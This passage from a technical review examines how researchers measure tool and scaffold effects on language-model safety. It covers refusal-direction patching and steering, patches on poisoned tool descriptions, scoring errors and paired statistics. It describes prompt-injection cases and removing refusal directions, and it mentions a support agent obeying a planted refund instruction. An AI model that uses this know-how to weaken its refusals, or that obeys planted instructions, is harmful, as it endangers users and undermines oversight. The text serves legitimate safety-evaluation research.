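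The researchers followed only the runs that were unsafe before the patch, so they didn't count any safe runs that the patch made unsafe. Chance could also inflate the percentages that reverted, as it could for the requests selected because a model refused them in chat. The Llama results give some reason for concern, because tools lowered its average refusal projection by a negligible amount, so the patch changed little on average, yet 13% of its unsafe calls still reverted. But the projection moved up or down for individual prompts, so 13% isn't a clean estimate of chance. Repeating the runs without a patch would provide one.

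A patch along a random direction would also help, but the published random-direction test used a different intervention. The researchers removed a direction from the activations at every layer and measured how often the model refused harmful requests in chat. They also removed the direction of the model's average activation. A dash marks conditions in which at least a quarter of the outputs were repetitive or not language.

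| Model | Nothing removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed | Average-activation direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 94% | 78% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 69% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | – | 68% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 62% | 69% | 34% |

Removing a random direction changed refusal by at most two points, so removing any arbitrary direction doesn't produce these effects. But random directions are a weak control, because a model's activations vary little along most of them. In Llama, removing the average-activation direction lowered refusal by 35 points, five times as much as removing the refusal direction.

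Removing the refusal direction also doesn't reduce refusals in every model. In chat, it made Qwen refuse more. With tools, it lowered Qwen's unsafe calls from 46% to 23.5% of prompts, a larger drop than the roughly 12 points from restoring the signal. The two interventions act on different layers, so they needn't have exactly opposite effects. But if removing the signal and restoring it both reduce tool calls, a drop in calls doesn't prove that the model has recovered its refusal. Gemma's 90% should be read with the same caution, because it comes from about 39 unsafe calls and removing an adjusted version of the direction raised Gemma's chat refusals to 100%.

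Steering gives slightly better evidence than patching that the direction is relevant to safety. It adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the model's activations, whereas patching copies a value from another run. In Mistral, adding a small multiple cut the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe tool calls from 27% to 17% and left harmless tool use unchanged. A multiple large enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of harmless ones.

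### Why this is partial mediation

Resetting the projection creates one of the hypothetical conditions in Pearl's account of mediation. The tool is the treatment, the refusal projection is the mediator, and the patched run has the tool but keeps the mediator at the level it would have had without the tool. In Qwen, unsafe calls fell from 50% to roughly 38% of prompts, assuming the patch made no safe runs unsafe. The drop of about 12 points depends on the lowered signal, while the remaining 38 points are the direct effect, which doesn't pass through this particular measurement of the signal.

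That direct effect could still involve refusal. The patch resets one number at one layer and one token, but the model may also represent refusal along other directions, at other layers or in earlier tokens. In Llama, the direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the one computed from chat, so the patch may have reset the wrong signal. Gupta and colleagues therefore call the direction a partial mediator. The patch also can't separate the tools' effect on this signal from the effect of the prompts' different wording.

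### Swapping a malicious instruction for a harmless one

A stronger claim comes from Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*. They took 50 cases of poisoned tool descriptions and wrote a harmless version of each, about the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, they copied the whole state of the last token from the malicious version to the harmless one, and then the other way round. Their score measures whether the probabilities for the next token moved towards the donor's:

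shift = cos(p_patched, p_donor) − cos(p_patched, p_recipient).

At layers 48 and 64 of 80, the average shift was about 0.09 in both directions. The researchers conclude that the state at these depths is necessary and sufficient to drive the output towards the malicious version.

In 44 of the 50 cases, however, the malicious and harmless versions had the same most likely first token. Among the other six, patching produced the donor's token five times in one direction and six times in the other. The shift for a single case can't exceed 1, so these six could contribute up to 0.12 to an average over 50, enough to account for the whole average of 0.09.

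The first token is also a poor measure of whether these attacks succeed. If an attack is meant to change an email's recipient, for example, a model that follows it and one that resists it could both start with the same tool call and differ only at the address, many tokens later. A better test would patch the state just before the address and compare the logits of the two recipients.

The second problem is that copying a late state from the last token can make the patch succeed automatically. The model computes its next token from the last token's state at the final layer, so replacing that state must reproduce the donor's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this formally in *Whose Effect Is It?*. In GPT-OSS 120B, Syed and Yasaei's patch recovered exactly 100% of the difference at the last layer in all 50 cases. This confirms that the code works, but any two prompts would produce the same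 result. Recovery at earlier layers is more informative. It rose from 8% at the first layer to 28% at 40% of the model's depth and 67% at 63%, which suggests that much of the relevant information reaches the last token in the middle of the network.

Whole-state patches also copy everything that differs between the two versions, including the topic and wording of the inserted instruction, so they don't isolate a signal about safety. Because the swaps are between malicious and harmless content, they can't explain why a payload succeeds more often in one channel than another. Explaining that would require copying states between the chat and tool versions of the same malicious case.

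Syed and Yasaei also argue that patching recovers a signal missed by linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. But at layers 48 and 64, their probes distinguished malicious from harmless versions with 91 to 95% accuracy within each channel. The probes failed to transfer between channels at layer 64, where a probe trained on one channel scored 50 to 55% on the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two channels may use different directions, as the researchers suggest. Alternatively, the tool format may shift all activations past the probe's threshold, so that the probe gives every prompt the same label. An AUROC for the transferred probes would distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

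### Steering against the JSON format

Pan and colleagues used steering to test whether the JSON format of tool specifications weakens refusal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmful requests with JSON and with flattened specifications, and averaged the difference in activations to get a "schema direction". They then kept the JSON in the prompt and subtracted this direction at one layer as the model wrote its answer.

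| Model's response | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 5% | 47.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Makes a valid harmful tool call | 95% | 45% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gives invalid output | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

At strength 4, harmful calls fell by 50 points, and most of the calls that were no longer harmful became refusals rather than broken output. This is evidence that the direction affects refusal, because we would expect more invalid answers if the steering had only disrupted the model. At strength 8, the rate of harmful calls was low mostly because the model could no longer produce a usable answer.

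The result is weaker evidence that JSON lowers refusal through this direction. For harmful requests, the schema direction points partly away from the refusal direction at every layer, so subtracting it pushes the activations towards refusal. That could make the model refuse more often, regardless of what had weakened its refusal. The researchers compared the schema direction with random directions when measuring its angle to the refusal direction, but they don't report steering with random directions. The test also has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model became more cautious about everything.

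Patching would change the activation by a more natural amount than the arbitrary strengths of 4, 8 and 12. An experimenter could take the activation from the flattened version of each request and copy its component along the schema direction into the JSON run. The change would then be as large as the one the format itself causes.

### Signals that can be read but don't control the action

Llama's refusal projection predicted unsafe calls well, but resetting it had little effect. Three studies from October 2026 use harmless tasks to examine this gap between reading a signal and controlling behaviour.

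In the first, the same direction does both. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, Qwen3-8B calls a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model answers in text. Copying the last token's whole state at layer 24 from the first prompt to the second produced a tool call every time. The researchers then averaged the difference between the two states to get a single vector, which they added to the "discuss" prompts or subtracted from the "write" prompts. Their sufficiency score is the rise in the tool-call logit after addition, divided by the original gap between the prompts:

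(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03.

Subtracting the vector gave a matching necessity score of 1.04. The researchers had kept only pairs where the verb changed the decision, so a strong effect on similar pairs is expected. In a harder test, on long customer-service conversations with many tools, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls in 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 1.5% of decisions, and adding one changed 0%.

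This result allows another interpretation of the refusal-signal patches. A model can have a direction that controls whether it calls a tool at all, even for harmless work. If the refusal direction overlaps with this direction, resetting the refusal signal would stop unsafe calls without making the model better at recognising harm. Measuring the angle between the two directions in the same model would be a simple first check.

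Gong and colleagues also needed input controls to find which part of the scaffold makes the model inclined to call tools. With the full scaffold, the probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests to analyse code. Removing the template that shows how to format a call brought both close to zero. With only that template, both were above 0.99. Removing the tool specifications from the full scaffold raised the probability to 0.95 for neutral requests and 0.41 for analysis requests. So the template created the tendency to call, while the specifications made it depend more on the request. Patching located the decision inside the model, but it couldn't have shown how much each part of the prompt contributed.

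*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) separates readable signals from causal ones more clearly. Its agents sometimes asked unnecessary questions, such as which draft to send when only one matched the request. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the agent was about to ask and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four of five model families, the second probe showed that the agent's activations correctly represented the request as clear, even when the agent went on to ask.

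Changing the activation along the first probe's direction turned 72 to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the family. The researchers also changed the ambiguity signal in two of the families. Setting it to "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 questions in one and none of 76 in the other, so improving these models' ability to detect ambiguity would probably not have fixed the problem.

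The high figures come from shifting the signal well beyond its average in runs where the agent acted. Setting it to that average changed only 12 to 20% of decisions in four families, but 75% in the fifth. The random controls used this smaller shift, so they don't show what a random shift as large as the first would do. Another direction can also be a more demanding control than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller shift changed all 76 decisions when applied along the direction between prompts that say "always ask" and "never ask", but only 9 along the probe's direction.

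Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study a different failure, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. It occurred in 45 to 67% of cases across three models, but disappeared when the scaffold showed the agent its own previous question. This is a good reason to try easy changes to the input before looking for a cause in the activations.

The third study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a negative result. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid and stored the activations of its last 12 reasoning tokens. They could predict fairly well from these activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. But steering the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations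 of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the text worked much better. Adding a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct switched its preference in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence switched the preference 9.6% of the time.

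The contrast is weaker than it looks because the readable signal was how decided the model was, while the steering tried to change which move it chose. The steering's failure therefore doesn't show that the readable signal has no effect. The 12-token patch also left the prompt and all the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use them.

### When a patch misleads

The same limitation affects patches between chat and tool prompts, which usually have different lengths. Replacing a whole layer requires two prompts with the same number of tokens in matching positions. When the lengths differ, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, copies positions from the start up to the length of the shorter input. If one prompt has tool specifications near the beginning, every later position would pair unrelated words. Experimenters can avoid this by patching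 only the last token, but later layers can then still read the tool specifications from the other positions. Padding the chat prompt makes the lengths equal but adds new content.

A patched state may also be one the model would never produce by itself. It mixes two runs, and later layers may respond to the mismatch instead of the intended signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a case in a small model where copying the states of two words changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the entire input. Using donor states from real, closely matched prompts reduces this risk compared with using zeros or random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda also cite a finding by Zhang and Nanda (2023) that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than in an influential earlier study.

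Other parts of the network can also compensate for a patch. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backup components replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so the patched component's measured effect was less than a third of its actual effect. Redundancy in a scaffold can similarly hide the effect of removing a tool or memory.

Patching along a single direction can create an effect that isn't present in either run. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first records whether tools are present, and later layers ignore it. The second controls refusal and is the same in both runs. The difference between the runs is (1, 0), and copying the whole activation from one run to the other doesn't change refusal. But a patch along the diagonal, which weights both numbers equally, adds (0.5, 0.5), so it changes the second number and affects refusal. An experimenter who tried only the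 diagonal would wrongly conclude that the tools affected refusal through that direction.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identified this illusion and proposed two checks. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the patch. In the example, this would leave only the second number, which is the same in both runs, so the effect would disappear. The other is to compare how much real examples vary along each part, since a part that barely varies is unlikely to explain ordinary differences in behaviour. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues dispute the original explanation of one such case, that the effect came from a normally dormant pathway in the model.

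Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the problem extends beyond dormant pathways. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. On one benchmark, directions trained to maximise the effect typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patches. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the model's real change in output. Gupta and colleagues computed their refusal direction from average activations rather than training it to produce a large effect, so such inflation is less likely. A whole-state patch at the same layer would still be a useful reference, but at more than 80% of the model's depth it might reproduce the chat answer almost automatically.

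All these experiments need access to a model's weights, or at least its activations, so outside researchers can run them only on open models. A scaffold's behavioural effects can differ between open and closed models, as they did for the web pages in AgentREVEAL. A pathway found in an open model is therefore only a hypothesis about a closed one, though the closed model's developer could test it directly.

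## When does the measurement, and not the model, produce the difference?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that both arms give the model the same task and score it the same way. Gringras found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) that a scaffold can unintentionally change either the task or the scoring. The study first appeared in March, and its October version corrects several results and withdraws part of the explanation.

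### A scaffold that drops the answer options

Gringras put the same test questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both directly and inside three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model reasons step by step and can call a calculator, a text search over its own prompt and a scratchpad.
- **Critic:** a second call to the same model reviews the first answer for bias and errors, and the model may revise it once.
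- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate "worker" call, and combines the results in a final call.

Of 62,808 runs, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded runs were 2,000 tests of sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) answered by Gemini 2.5 Pro but recorded under Gemini 3 Pro. The March version had named Gemini 3 Pro the most sycophantic model because of those runs.

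The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answering without social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common false beliefs | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | Not siding with the user's opinion | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
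| All four, pooled | | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The models gave safe answers in 75.9% of direct runs. Map-reduce lowered that rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), and the other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct rate. The ReAct result is weak evidence about tools because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras has records. In the other recorded runs, ReAct was a single model call with a longer prompt.

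The two benchmarks with large losses under map-reduce, TruthfulQA and BBQ, are multiple-choice. In map-reduce, only the final call is sure to contain the whole question. In a sample of prompts that Gringras inspected, the answer options appeared in half of the prompts that asked the model to split a question, but in at most 4% of the workers' prompts. For example, a worker might have to explain what happens to swallowed chewing gum without seeing the options, and the final call then has to match that explanation to one of them.

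Splitting the task here also removes content, so the change is not purely structural. Extra reasoning doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. On 200 questions, asking five models to reason at length in a single call changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points. However, map-reduce did not significantly lower accuracy on a control set of two-option questions about AI, possibly because a worker can answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the options.

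### Putting the options back

To test this explanation, Gringras built a variant of map-reduce that adds the answer options to every worker's prompt, and ran it on 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions per model. The result is the share of the loss that the variant reverses:

recovery = (variant − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce).

In the March figures, Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% directly, 75.0% under map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored, so it recovered 12.5 of the 14 points it lost, or 89%. In the October version, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4, which had lost less, recovered none.

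This is good evidence that the missing options cause much of the loss on these two benchmarks. But the variant also tells the workers to consider the options, so part of the recovery could come from that instruction. The remaining loss may not be structural either, because a worker that sees the options may still lack other content, such as the passage that a BBQ question refers to. Giving every worker the entire question along with its sub-question would better isolate the effect of splitting the task.

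The March version used the recovery figures to attribute 40 to 89% of the whole loss to the change of format and the remaining 11 to 60% to "genuine alignment effects". In the October version, Gringras says the pooled loss can't be split between format and reasoning, because the variant covers only two of the four benchmarks.

The March version also relied on an experiment in which map-reduce made almost no difference when the question format stayed the same. Gringras now acknowledges that this experiment sent the full question, including any options, to every call, so it didn't test what happens when workers don't receive the options. It does suggest that making several calls does little harm if each call has all the content.

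### The same question in two formats

A worker that doesn't see the answer options has to treat a multiple-choice question as open-ended, so Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both formats. These are the shares of safe answers, or of correct answers for the last two tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
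| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models look 5 to 20 points safer on the three safety benchmarks when the questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. The format can also change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in the multiple-choice version, and Opus 4.6 had the best in the open-ended one.

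Open-ended questions raised scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but map-reduce lowered them, so format alone is a less likely explanation for the map-reduce loss. More likely, map-reduce lowers scores because it mixes the formats, with workers answering one version of the question and the final call answering the other.

The scoring also changes with the format. Software reads the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judges open-ended answers using a separate set of rules for each benchmark. The gap of 5 to 20 points therefore combines the effects of format and scoring, and a lenient judge could produce part of it. The March version described a check of 30 open-ended answers as an expert manual audit, but according to the October version a model did the check, with no independent human review. To separate the two effects, people could score answers in both formats by one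 rule, without knowing which scaffold produced them.

The size of the gap also depends on details of the software. The March version reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points, which was later revised. The open-ended rate was 99.2% in both versions, so only the multiple-choice rate changed. Gringras doesn't attribute the revision to a single cause, but answer extraction can have effects this large. In another BBQ test, reading the last option that Llama 4 named, instead of the first, raised its measured accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%.

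### Scoring errors that look like safety effects

Scoring errors are most misleading when a scaffold changes how often they occur. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both in chat and as an agent. If the scorer misses 5% of refusals in chat and 20% in longer agent outputs, the measured refusal rates are 76% and 64%. The scaffold would then appear to lower the refusal rate by 12 percentage points.

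An early version of Gringras's study detected refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench by keyword. A judge model later rescored the same 11,622 responses, and the two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The keyword detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras compared under both methods. It flagged leaked information in 39.3% of 407 intermediate calls, compared with 4.4% for the judge. It also showed DeepSeek's score on borderline requests falling by 14.2 points, while the judge showed it rising by 3.6. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces unnecessary refusals, was about the same size under both methods.

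Replacing keywords with a judge doesn't rule out measurement error, because judges can disagree too. Opus 4.6 agreed well with the main judge on these benchmarks (kappa 0.86), but GPT-5.2 reached only 0.49 on a sample of 50 responses. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Hand-labelling a random sample of responses from every arm would show whether the error rate changes with the scaffold.

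Answers that the software can't read are a related problem. For Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct raised the share of unreadable multiple-choice answers from 1.0% to 3.4%. Gringras finds that ReAct lowered the model's measured safety by 1.6 points if these answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out. The first figure measures the whole system's reliability, and the second is closer to measuring the model's choices when it gives a readable answer.

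Reading the raw outputs can reveal errors that don't show up in the statistics. Gringras tested commercial agent frameworks and found a 48-point accuracy gap between two of them. The scoring software had been counting the pronoun "I" as answer option I, which penalised the framework that produced longer answers. Fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras also found that the BBQ prompts had left out the answer options. As a result, no model chose the "unknown" answer, which had looked like severe bias.

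### Averages that hide opposite effects

The critic's pooled effect of −0.8 points combines a 7.6-point loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Without BBQ, the pooled effect would have been a safety gain of about 2 points. The near-zero average therefore depends on how many questions Gringras took from each benchmark.

"Less safe" is also a misleading description of the loss on BBQ. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that gives the answer, and others come with a passage that leaves it open, so the correct answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on the open questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. This is consistent with the critic looking for bias and making the model too reluctant to commit to an answer.

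In a separate experiment, Gringras varied the review instructions while keeping the number of calls fixed. Minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points in Opus and 22 in Mistral Large 2. So the critic's effect probably comes mainly from the instructions in its prompt, not from the additional call.

Averaging over models can hide even larger changes. Map-reduce had almost no average effect on sycophancy, but the share of Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%. Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models' shares changed by about 4 points or less.

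One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeat the user's politics or opinions. Opus resisted in 18.7% of cases when they did and 46.0% when they didn't. But Opus wrote the sub-questions itself, so this comparison has the same weakness as grouping runs by the number of tool calls. The questions where Opus is more likely to agree with the user may also be the ones where it repeats the user's views in the sub-questions.

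### Comparing outcomes in pairs

Even with sound scoring, an experimenter has to distinguish a component's effect from chance. Giving every request to both arms helps, because a request that is hard in one arm is usually hard in the other. For the average difference between arms A and B,

variance = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n,

where n is the number of requests. The more the outcomes in the two arms vary together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that an unpaired analysis typically needs 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Gringras's ReAct result shows the difference on a single data set. The 95% interval for the effect is −1.2 to −0.2 when the analysis uses the pairing, and −1.7 to +0.2 when it treats all runs as independent.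 Only the first excludes zero.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusal, the standard paired test is McNemar's. For the 228 refusals that Claude Opus 4.6 lost with tools and the 96 it gained in the study by Takehi and colleagues, the test statistic is

(228 − 96)² / (228 + 96) = 53.8,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

With small samples, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how likely a split at least this lopsided would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. Six changes in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.03, and five to none give 0.06. An experiment with 50 requests and one outcome per request therefore can't show a significant difference smaller than 12 points. Five of the 20 entries in Lee and colleagues' table of chemistry scaffolds are that large. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*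 (2026) cites a position paper that advises against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, which would include many agent safety experiments.

### Repeated samples and clustered errors

Some of the noise comes from which requests the experimenter happened to choose, and some from randomness in the model's answers. Running each request several times reduces only the second kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the variance of the average score by a third and four by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

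Adding new requests usually helps a test detect smaller differences than repeating the same ones does. In another of Miller's examples, a paired test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one sample per question and 7.5 points with ten. Using the same number of runs on ten times as many questions would lower the detectable difference to about 4.2 points. But good harmful requests for agents take a long time to write, and repeats are still useful when there are few requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. When it does, averaging repeated answers in a paired design can reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per question can.

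Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeated sampling, because it changes the behaviour under test. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one that it always answers correctly. In one of Miller's examples, zero temperature triples the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

Repeated runs of a request also aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat each request as a cluster. Kotawala gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

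design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of runs per cluster and ICC is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. For the web agent of Chiang and colleagues, with three runs of each of ten requests, a correlation of 0.8 would give a design effect of 2.6, and the 30 runs would be worth about 12 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole clusters instead of single runs.

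A cluster can contain several requests that share a web page, scenario or template, or that are paraphrases of each other. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

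### How many requests a test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether removing a component changes the refusal rate by 5 points. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting such a change at the 5% significance level. With one run per request in each arm, the number of requests is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of requests whose outcome differs between the arms. In Gringras's data, 14.8% of the paired outcomes differed. With d = 0.148 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1455 / 0.0025, or about 457 requests.

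The number of requests needed depends heavily on d, the share of requests on which the two arms' outcomes differ, so d is worth estimating in a small pilot. In Kotawala's example, the arms have success rates of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between them. Their outcomes then differ on about 33% of requests, and detecting the 5-point difference takes 1,028 requests.

An interaction needs more data because it is the difference between two effects, such as a tool's effect with and without a web page. If the two effects vary independently across requests, their variances add, which doubles the number of requests needed. Each request also needs four runs instead of two, because the interaction combines four rates. Using the same 14.8% for both effects gives these approximate totals.

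| What the test should detect | Requests | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 5 points | 460 | 910 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 920 | 3,700 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 3,700 | 14,800 |

The last row matters because an interaction is often smaller than the effects it modifies, and detecting one half as large takes four times as many requests. The required number is lower if the two effects rise and fall together across requests. Testing many components raises it. According to Kotawala, a strict correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by 2.11.

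Few of the four-cell comparisons in agent safety come close to these numbers, and the one for the web agent used only ten requests.

### Claims of no effect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. To support a claim of no effect, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

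Gringras set the equivalence margin at 2 points. The interval for ReAct's pooled effect runs from −1.19 to −0.30, so the effect is both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalent. The critic also passes the equivalence test. But when Gringras tested the three scaffolds on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 effects passed. Map-reduce's effect on sycophancy narrowly failed, with an interval of −1.54 to +2.07. Even if it had passed, the result would have applied only to the average across models whose scores moved in opposite directions.

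Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. If the true difference is zero and 14.8% of outcomes differ between the arms, the test needs about 3,200 requests to have an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. The margin also has to suit the question. For the fake zoom result, a 2-point margin could be wider than the entire rise caused by the zoom tool, so passing the test would not rule out an effect of the tool's content.

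An insensitive measurement can also pass an equivalence test. For example, if a judge labels every response safe, all scaffolds look equivalent. Kaplan (2026) therefore included changes with a known effect, which a working test should detect. Kaplan and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which adapts Kaplan's method, also compare two samples from the same unchanged model, where a working test should find no difference. In a scaffold study, a second chat run can provide this comparison. The same run also addresses the problem of selecting requests by a single chat refusal.

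## What happens to these controls over many steps, and when the model suspects a test?

A control that changes one tool output is simple to interpret when the model answers immediately afterwards. In a longer run, the changed output leads to a different next call, and the result of that call changes the one after it. Ten steps later, the two arms may differ in their files, searches and plans as well as in the changed output. The change still caused the difference in outcome, but most of its effect may have passed through these later differences.

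### Forking a run

Experimenters can at least make both arms identical up to the change by forking the run:

1. Run the agent and save two things after every step: its context (all the text the model has read and written) and its environment, such as files and databases.
2. Choose a step k and restore both as they were when the tool returned its output.
3. Give one arm the recorded output and the other an altered one, such as a placeholder.
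4. Let the same model continue to the end many times in each arm, with fresh random sampling.
5. Score every continuation by the same rule and compare the rates.

The arm with the recorded output needs new continuations too, because the original run was only one sample. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, restored each to a random step and replayed the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A study that compared a repaired run only with the original failure would credit the repair with these successes.

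Both arms should also fork at the same step. Canale and Soulis had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered when it restarted just before its first irreversible action. Its average success rate from that point was 3.5%. Selecting runs based on a few noisy restarts could explain some of the gap between 3.5% and 27.7%, but the chance of recovery probably also depends on where the agent restarts.

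With 32 continuations per arm and rates near 50%, the difference between arms has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The estimate also applies only to the run that was forked, so a general claim about a component needs forks from many runs.

### Letting later steps vary or replaying them

In this invented example, an agent receives a harmful request and reads a web page at step 3. It may search once more before it answers. The experimenter forks the run at step 3 and replaces the page with a placeholder in one arm.

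| Output at step 3 | Searches again | Harmful answer after a second search | Harmful answer without one | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Placeholder | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

When the later steps can vary, the page raises harmful answers by 35 points, which is its total effect. To measure a direct effect, the experimenter replays the same recorded second search and its result in both arms and resamples only the answer. The page then raises harmful answers by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. The other 25 points arise because the page makes a second search more likely.

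These parts add up only because the page and the second search don't interact in this example. A developer deciding whether to filter such pages needs the total effect, because filtering will also change the deployed agent's later steps.

Editing the context while leaving the environment alone measures another kind of direct effect. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that the context and environment can then contradict each other. For example, if a tool call deleted a file, the experimenter can remove the deletion from the context, but the file is still missing. No real run would produce that combination. Forking the run before the deletion avoids the contradiction and measures the total effect.

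Resampling can mislead even when the experimenter changes nothing. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, redraws one action and lets the run continue. This also redraws every later action, so an irrelevant early step seems to matter whenever a decisive one follows it. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. If a support agent obeys a planted instruction to issue a refund, the rule is meant to pick the decision to issue it, not the call that carries it out. But with too few continuations, the decisive step's effect may not be statistically clear, and the rule could pick too early a step. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with known answers.

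### Restoring the context and environment together

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier step. It restores the context and the files in the agent's workspace, and adds the agent's notes on the abandoned attempt. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
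|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| Notes left out | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context without the files was worse than not rewinding. In one task, a script with a wrong setting overwrote six test files that had to stay unchanged. If only the context were rewound, the agent would have no record of the damage and would continue as if the files were intact.

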